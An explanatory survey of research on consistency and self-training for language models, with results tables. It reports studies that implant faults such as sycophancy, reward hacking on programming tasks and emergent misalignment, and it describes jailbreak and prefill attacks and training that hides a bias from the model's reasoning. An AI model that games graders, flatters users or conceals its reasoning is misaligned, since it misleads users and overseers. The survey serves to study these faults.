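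Li and colleagues designed their test so that an evaluator couldn't appear perfectly consistent by always replying "correct". For some tasks, they asked the model for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the evaluator had to tell which it was. For others, the evaluator chose between two options in random order. Guessing would produce consistency 50% of the time. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, and Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, was consistent 60% of the time.

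### Training on the cases that agree

To improve Alpaca-30B, the researchers collected its answers and verdicts, discarded the pairs that conflicted, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the fine-tuned model. The table shows their results averaged over six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia questions and replies to harmful requests. It also shows separate results for one task, in which the model changes a single number in an equation to reach a new total. For example, changing the 4 to a 1 in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 makes the total 52.

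| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, all tasks | 65.1% | 85.9% | 93.0% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of verdicts, all tasks | 79.9% | 87.2% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| Quality of answers, all tasks | 63.9% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
| Consistency, equation task | 71.2% | 82.4% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Correct answers, equation task | 44.1% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 47.5% |

Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came in the first round. Filtering out the conflicting pairs mattered, because fine-tuning on every pair barely changed consistency or answer quality. But about 70% of the final gain in answer quality came from one task, writing in the voice of a given persona even when the request conflicted with it.

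On the equation task, most of the improvement in the answers disappeared while consistency rose to 97%. The evaluator was asked only whether the new equation was true, so an answer that changed two numbers could pass even though it broke the rules of the task. This may explain why the improvement disappeared.

### How good the evaluator has to be

How much such a filter helps depends on how much more often the evaluator accepts correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the evaluator accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 correct and 20 wrong, so 67% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 80% of both kinds, only 50% of the accepted answers are correct, the same as without the filter, however confident its verdicts are. As with Lewis's witnesses, acceptance multiplies the odds that an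 answer is correct by the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

Li and colleagues' trivia results allow a rough estimate of these rates. Alpaca-30B got 66% of the questions right. The evaluator agreed with 80% of its answers, and those were right about 10 points more often than the rest. The evaluator must therefore have accepted about 82% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Discarding the answers it rejected raises accuracy only to 68%, and three rounds of training brought the model to just under that. By then the evaluator agreed with 96% of the answers, so it must have accepted at least 89% of the wrong ones.

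These figures probably overstate how many errors the evaluator shared. It had to choose between the model's answer and a misleading alternative the model had also written, so it couldn't reject both. The scoring also required an exact match and so can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently.

On the equation task, judging an answer was much easier than producing one, because checking an equation takes one calculation, while finding the right change may take many attempts. Before training, Alpaca-30B's verdicts were 97% accurate, but it solved only 44% of the problems. Pres and colleagues say self-improvement relies on judging being easier than answering. This wasn't the case for trivia, where the model either remembered a fact or didn't, and its verdicts were only 65% accurate.

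Training for agreement can also teach a model to favour its own work. In one task, the model rewrote a sentence in a given style, and the evaluator chose between the original and the rewrite. Picking the rewrite counted as being consistent. Alpaca-30B picked it 76% of the time before training and 94% after, although the rewrites were no better by GPT-4's scoring (89% before, 88% after). The accuracy of its style judgements rose from 75% to 85%, but most of the rewrites were good, so a habit of picking its own text could have produced part of that improvement. Distinguishing this habit from better judgement would require testing the model on equally good rewrites by another writer.

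### Stricter checks

If an evaluator accepts too many wrong answers, one remedy is to have it judge each answer several times and keep only the answers it accepts every time. For example, if an evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and its verdicts are independent, 33% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would pass five checks. If half the original answers were right, 97% of the remaining answers would be right, but only 17% of all answers would remain.

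Repeating the check helps less if the evaluator shares some of the generator's misconceptions. Suppose half of the wrong answers are slips, which the evaluator never accepts, and the other half come from misconceptions, which it accepts as often as right answers. It still accepts 40% of wrong answers overall, and after one check, 67% of the remaining answers are still right. But the figure is also 67% after five checks, because the first check removes all the slips and every check removes right answers and misconceptions at the same rate.

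Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, applied a strict filter of this kind to Qwen3 models that had already had reasoning training. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and checked each one in three stages:

1. Guess the question from the solution alone, then compare the guess with the real question.
2. Look for factual, arithmetic or logical errors.
3. Decide whether the solution is complete and correct.

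The model repeated every stage five times, and a solution had to pass every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question, without gold labels or outside tools. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on recent maths competitions (AIME and HMMT), difficult science and general questions (GPQA and HLE) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Test | Before training | Trained without a filter | Trained with the full filter |
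|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| HLE | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

The evidence for the filter is clearest in programming, where training without it made the model worse. In maths and science, the model improved even when it trained on everything it wrote, so filtering by its own evaluations accounts for only part of the gain. The size of that part is uncertain, because with three repetitions per stage instead of five, the AIME score was 61.0%, lower than with no filter.

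The form of the check also mattered. Asking only whether the solution was correct, with the same number of repetitions, gave 64.7% on AIME and 43.7% on HMMT. The three stages use different questions, so they may catch errors that repeating one question would miss.

Lee and Liang also tried using the filter only at test time, which takes up to 168 model calls per problem. This brought Qwen3-4B to 68.0% on AIME and 45.3% on HMMT. The fine-tuned model did slightly better with a single call, so fine-tuning gave roughly the same benefit as choosing among several answers.

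Maths scores rose by an average of 8.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.2 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The smallest model got slightly worse on HLE. Lee and Liang warn that the method could reinforce systematic mistakes, but they did not measure how many of the accepted solutions were wrong. The test scores rule out widespread damage, but they would not show whether a few misconceptions had become more firmly fixed.

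### Scores instead of verdicts

Self-rewarding training has the model grade its answers, whereas a filter treats all accepted answers alike. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them and is trained to favour the high-scoring ones. The trained model then writes and grades the responses for the next round.

According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), this method starts with some human supervision, a small set of human-written examples that teach the model to follow instructions and to evaluate answers. Models from later rounds were better at both following instructions and grading, although the paper predicts that the gains will eventually level off. A later version, meta-rewarding, also trains the model directly on examples of good and bad grading.

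Confidence rewards don't use a written evaluation. INTUITOR (2025) uses the model's own confidence as the reward, which Lee and Liang class as learning from internal feedback. The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) links the two approaches by treating the self-assigned reward as the log probability the model gives its own response. Rewarding that quantity sharpens the model's initial distribution, much as majority vote does.

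A response's probability is a poor measure of its quality, because common wording is probable whether or not it is right. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, compared the probabilities Gemma-2-9B gave to responses that followed the instructions and responses that did not. The response that followed the instructions was more probable only 57.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the task was to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, the model did worse than chance, often giving short, generic emails with too few placeholders a higher probability than correct ones. A reward based on raw probability would therefore favour the kind of text the model already tends to write.

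### Training the evaluator

Better verdicts would help all these methods. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, trained a model to compare two responses without using human preferences as training labels. For each pair, the model writes eight critiques, each ending in a verdict of +1 for one response or −1 for the other. The pseudo-label is the sign of

average of the current verdicts + average of the pseudo-labels from earlier rounds

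For example, three verdicts of +1 and five of −1 average −0.25. Earlier labels of +1, +1, +1 and −1 average +0.5. The sum is +0.25, so the label stays at +1 even though most of the current verdicts are −1. The model receives a reward of 1 for matching the label and −1 for contradicting it. Critiques that match the label and most resemble the others receive an extra 0.1.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
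|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Majority vote | 69.5% | 71.7% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

These scores are averages over five benchmarks of preference judgments. ConsistRM slightly outperformed the same kind of reinforcement learning with human labels. Removing the earlier labels cut the larger model's score to 70.4%, below its score before training. Keeping the earlier labels makes it harder for a temporary swing in the verdicts to reinforce itself, although it would also preserve a mistake the model had made from the beginning. In practice, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 92% during training.

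Liang and colleagues used human labels to help choose the training data. They removed every pair on which all eight of the model's initial verdicts matched the human label, which concentrated the training on pairs that were difficult for the model. This filtering could not have been done without labels.

They also tried replacing the bonus for similar critiques with one for confident wording. Qwen3-4B's average on two of the benchmarks fell from 68.2% to about 65.4%, which was lower than the 66.7% it scored with no bonus. The researchers suspect that the model became overconfident in mistaken wording.

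### Which side should change

*RankAlign* (2025) resolves conflicts between a model's answers and its verdicts by changing the verdicts. It trains the model so that its verdicts rank answers in the same order as its probabilities of producing them. This reduced the gap between the two by 31.8% on average. But "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct names for the same condition, and a model will produce the first far more often. An evaluator that learned to follow those probabilities would treat the rarer name as a worse answer.

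Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. They prove that, for an idealised model whose answers and verdicts express the same beliefs,

odds that the evaluator accepts an answer = P(answer, when asked for a right one) / P(answer, when asked for a wrong one) × *r*

Here *r* accounts for how much more common an answer's wording is in one setting than in the other, and the researchers assume it is close to 1. Suppose a model asked for a right answer says "heart attack" 60% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 3% of the time, but asked for a wrong answer, it says them 2% and 0.1% of the time. Each answer is 30 times as likely when the model is asked for a right answer, so an evaluator that accepts both equally is consistent with the model's answers, even though the model says "heart attack" far more often. Some of the apparent conflict between answers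 and verdicts therefore comes from how researchers measure it. A simpler correction, which divides an answer's probability by its probability without the question, raised Gemma-2-9B's score on following instructions from 57.5% to 81.0% without any training.

Their training method, FLORA, trains the model's corrected answer probabilities to follow the evaluator's ranking, on tasks chosen because the model judges better than it answers. With some gold labels added, FLORA raised Gemma-4-31B's score for ranking correct programs above faulty ones from 72.9% to 94.2%, while fine-tuning on labels alone reached 84.5%. For Qwen3.5-9B on the same task, however, fine-tuning on labels alone did better than FLORA.

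In these experiments, a version of Li and colleagues' filter lowered the ranking score by 19.5 points in one case and raised it by 26.9 in another. All these scores are for fixed sets of responses, and Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether the models' own answers improved.

*Self-CTRL*, in which Pres and colleagues trained either a model's behaviour or its description of that behaviour, includes an experiment where the better side was known. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate flips of 100 biased coins. For half of the coins, the model saw flips but never the probability of heads. It could imitate these coins but not state their biases. Consistency training then rewarded each stated probability *p* by how well it predicted the model's own *h* heads and *t* tails:

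reward = [*h* log *p* + *t* log(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*)

This is highest when *p* equals the share of heads, so the model learns to state 0.7 from 70 heads and 30 tails. The researchers measured accuracy with *R*², which is 1 for perfect statements and 0 for stating the average bias for every coin. On the 40 coins in this training, *R*² against the true biases rose from −0.40 to 0.60. On ten other coins it reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 reached by a copy trained directly on the true biases of the other 90 coins.

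The stated probabilities became more accurate because they had to match the model's flips, which it had learned from real data. Training the flips to match the stated probabilities instead would have made the model just as consistent, but it would have overwritten what the model had learned about the coins.

For rules about refusing requests, neither the model's behaviour nor its stated rule is reliably better. Pres and colleagues reduced harmful compliance by changing the model's behaviour, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Their comparison model was rewarded for responses it would itself endorse, without reference to a stated rule. It did slightly better on one test of whether its refusals matched its descriptions, so the stated rule was not essential to that improvement.

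When training changed the model's rule instead of its answer, the new rule was sometimes less relevant to the request. One request was for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Both the original model and the model trained to describe itself accurately wrote the policy. The trained model's new rule for requests about human control over AI was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems or commit physical harm. Writing the policy did not break that rule, so the rule and the response received a perfect consistency score.

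The score came from a jury of eight evaluators, each instructed to reject any rule that did not concern the request. But the jurors were all the same model with different moral outlooks in their prompts, so they could all miss the same problems. In earlier versions of the training, the model could satisfy the evaluator even more simply. It often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which was too vague for its behaviour to contradict.

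## Consistency training on models with a built-in fault

Consistency training might preserve bad habits as well as wrong answers. This is hard to measure in ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly which faults they have. Africa and Mani therefore gave open-weight models known faults, trained them for consistency, and measured whether each fault became more or less common.

### Three phases, four faults

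Each run had three phases:

1. Fine-tune a model on examples that give it one fault.
2. Have the faulty model answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to turn its answers into pseudo-labels.
3. Fine-tune the faulty model on those pseudo-labels.

The researchers compared how often the fault appeared after phase 1 and after phase 3. They left out runs in which phase 1 had not produced the fault.

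| Fault | Training examples | Test | Rate after phase 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Confirming users' correct answers to arithmetic problems | Users give wrong answers | 78% |
| Reward hacking | Cheating on programming tasks | 24 tasks that allow cheating, such as choosing one's own grader | 76% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18% |
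| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which praise went with mentions of ambience | Reviews that break this pattern | 40% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. Africa and Mani produced it with only about 20 problems about greatest common divisors. The user was right in all of them, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example.

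Faults that researchers add this quickly may respond differently from ones that develop during a model's normal training. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o, to judge many of the responses, including whether they agreed with the user, so some of the measured changes could be due to judging errors.

### Seven ways to train for agreement

Five of the methods produce pseudo-labels:

- Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one whose tokens have the highest average log probability.
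- Diverse-Decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks the best.
- Multi-View Consistency asks for an answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning and in a structured format. It keeps the direct answer if it matches at least one of the others.
- Self-Refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-Rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5, then trains it on the answer with the score in front.

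The other two methods use pairs of prompts. A clean prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which is 7. The biased version adds that the user thinks it is 14. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) samples the model's response *y* to the clean prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give the same response to the biased one:

loss = −log P(*y* | biased prompt)

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced this method and found that training against one bias also reduced eight others. The method requires a prompt without the bias, which can't always be written. For example, if a model favours the first option in a list, every prompt that lists the options has the bias, because one of them has to come first.

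Irpan, Turner and colleagues proposed activation consistency training (ACT) in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). ACT compares the network's activations instead of its responses, training the model's activations on the biased prompt to match the original model's activations on the clean prompt. The loss is the average squared difference between them, over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts end with. Neither BCT nor ACT uses gold labels.

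### When choosing the best answer strengthens a fault

Africa and Mani prove how sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one affects the chance of a fault. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* has the fault. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to have the fault as a random one, and sampling more answers never lowers that probability. If η never rises with the score, both effects are reversed.

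The proof uses the fact that the best of *k* scores is below a given value only if all *k* scores are. Larger samples therefore shift the winning score upwards, and the chosen answer's chance of having the fault is the average of η over these higher scores.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low. The fault appears in 70% of the high-scoring answers and 50% of the low-scoring ones, so a random answer has it 60% of the time. The best of three answers is a high-scoring one unless all three score low, which happens one time in eight. The best answer therefore has the fault with probability 7/8 × 70% + 1/8 × 50%, or about 68%. With 16 answers this rises to almost 70%, the rate among high-scoring answers, which it can never exceed. If the fault were equally common at both scores, picking the best answer would not change how often it appears.

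The proposition assumes that the answers are independent samples from the same distribution, which isn't true of Diverse-Decoding. It also describes only the pseudo-labels, and fine-tuning on them may change the model in other ways.

### Most faults shrank, but sycophancy grew

The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last row also includes the runs on larger models.

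| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
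| Plain self-training (control) | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Runs in which the fault fell, all seven methods | 63% | 72% | 50% | 25% |

Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, but one usually fell with training and the other usually didn't. A fault's starting rate therefore can't by itself explain how training affects it.

The sycophancy results varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 17 points for the five pseudo-label methods, larger than any of their average changes. Nearly all of these methods' average increase of 4.1 points came from one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which became 19.8 points more sycophantic on average and so added about 4 points to the five-model average. The version of the same model that Meta had trained as an assistant changed by −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that assistant training protects against this effect, and recommend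 correcting sycophancy before training for consistency.

BCT and ACT had the largest effects, but they may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models averaged 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT, when guessing would give 25%. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat on a programming task. The sycophancy judge had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected", so even a muddled response counted as one or the other. How much damage the training did is unclear, because the paper's tables of MMLU scores conflict. One gives an average of about 52% for the pseudo-label methods, but another, covering the same number of runs, gives individual models averages between 25% and 42%.

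The pattern changed in models with 70 billion parameters. Reward hacking rose by 23 points on average and fell in none of the 10 runs. Emergent misalignment fell in all 10, by an average of 22 points. These results come from two models, with one run per method, so they justify testing large models separately but are not good evidence of a trend.

### Was selection responsible?

Africa and Mani sorted answers by score into ten groups and measured how often the fault appeared in each. In most cases, the rate varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For Diverse-Decoding on one of the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%. Choosing only from the best group could change the average by only about 5 points, so selection can't explain the larger effects. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, training on a single answer per prompt reduced reward hacking about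 as much as training on the best of up to 16.

In the control, the model wrote one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and trained on every answer without any selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as many of the consistency methods did. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a model on its own text, whether or not a method checks that text for agreement.

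The control did not increase average sycophancy, while four of the five pseudo-label methods did. Africa and Mani take this as evidence that scoring and selection amplify sycophancy. However, the two methods with the largest increases, Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, don't choose among several answers, and only Multi-View Consistency had a statistically significant difference from the control. The control also looks less harmless when runs are counted individually, since sycophancy fell in only 30% of them.

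Results were similar when a separate reward model chose the answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses the same procedure, in which a learned reward is used to pick the best of several answers.

### Brittle and stable faults

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens brittle faults, which vary from one answer to the next, and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Reward hacking varied much more. Some answers repeated the same question to raise a count, while others tried to guess the test cases.

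To measure this, they compared the pseudo-labels that an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The pseudo-labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but a difference between two models is only indirect evidence of how stable a fault is within one model.

The explanation also fits emergent misalignment poorly. The paper describes this fault as coherent, yet consistency training reduced it more reliably than any other fault. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking increased at 70 billion parameters because larger models cheat more coherently. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A better test would measure each fault's stability first and use it to predict the effect of training.

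### When the clean answers are sound

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy in models without an added fault. They trained the models on questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then measured how often the models avoided wrong suggestions on MMLU.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
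| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points. The models therefore became better at keeping to the answers they would have given without a suggestion, but those answers hardly improved.

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe if it behaves badly on clean prompts. When they trained models to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), they used only harmful requests that the model already refused when asked directly.

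Africa and Mani attribute their opposite result to this, since their faulty models' responses to clean prompts often contained the fault. That makes sense in general, but it doesn't fully explain the sycophancy result, because the clean prompt in their own example contains no suggested answer for the model to agree with. Damage to the models may be part of the explanation.

An experiment in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (Gautam and Shah, 2026) better isolates the role of the clean responses. Gautam and Shah trained models on harmful advice, such as dangerous tips about extreme sports, with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that described the bad behaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, ties the behaviour to that instruction. The models behaved well without the instruction, but 29 to 40% of their responses were misaligned when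 it was present.

The researchers then applied BCT, using as targets about 200 responses that each model had given without the instruction. Misalignment when the instruction was present fell to nearly zero, while training on 200 ordinary examples had a much smaller effect. These models also had a built-in fault, but it didn't appear in their responses without the instruction, so training on those responses removed it. A commenter asked whether the models might learn to ignore all system instructions, regardless of content. The researchers agreed that the models might ignore requests for harmful advice, but hadn't tested whether they also lost useful abilities.

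Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, also assume that the model behaves correctly on one prompt of each pair. Their method has the current model respond to the biased prompt, then trains it towards tokens to which the original model assigns high probability after the clean prompt. This reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while a version of BCT reduced it to 11.2%. The method also largely avoided BCT's side effects, which included a 28-point drop in one model's score on MATH-500.

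### Fixing one fault can worsen another

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended these methods to more kinds of failure. One was the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there. BCT stopped these attacks completely. ACT couldn't help because it compares activations over the prompt. The attack comes after the prompt, so those activations are the same with and without it.

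In another failure, Gemma 3 27B wrote increasingly distressed-sounding replies after a user rejected its answers many times. BCT almost eliminated these replies, while ACT and two related methods made them more common. But after BCT, 87% of jailbreak attempts on the model succeeded, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues explain that staying calm and continuing to help is the right response to repeated rejection but the wrong response to a dangerous request.

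BCT can also hide a bias without removing it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that models trained with BCT were less likely to mention the user's hint in their reasoning, even when the hint had changed their answer. This happens because BCT trains the model to copy the clean response, which never mentions a hint. Their alternative rewards the model only for choosing the suggested answer equally often with and without the hint. It largely preserved the models' tendency to mention hints.

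### Correct hints lose their influence too

All these methods train the model to ignore the hint, but users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT and two newer methods on the same 1,213 questions. They then added either a correct or a wrong hint to questions that the models answered wrongly without one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

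The training data help explain this. The hint was correct on 239 of the questions, but Gemma 2 2B had answered 144 of those incorrectly without the hint. On those 144, BCT trained the model to give its original wrong answer despite the correct hint.

The effect also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When a wrong hint came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of its influence. Tests that use only wrong hints in the training position would miss both problems.

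Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT more selective with gold labels. They kept the model's clean answer if it was right, replaced it if only the hint was right, and dropped the question if both were wrong. The model then lost less of its ability to use correct hints, but it also became worse at resisting wrong ones.
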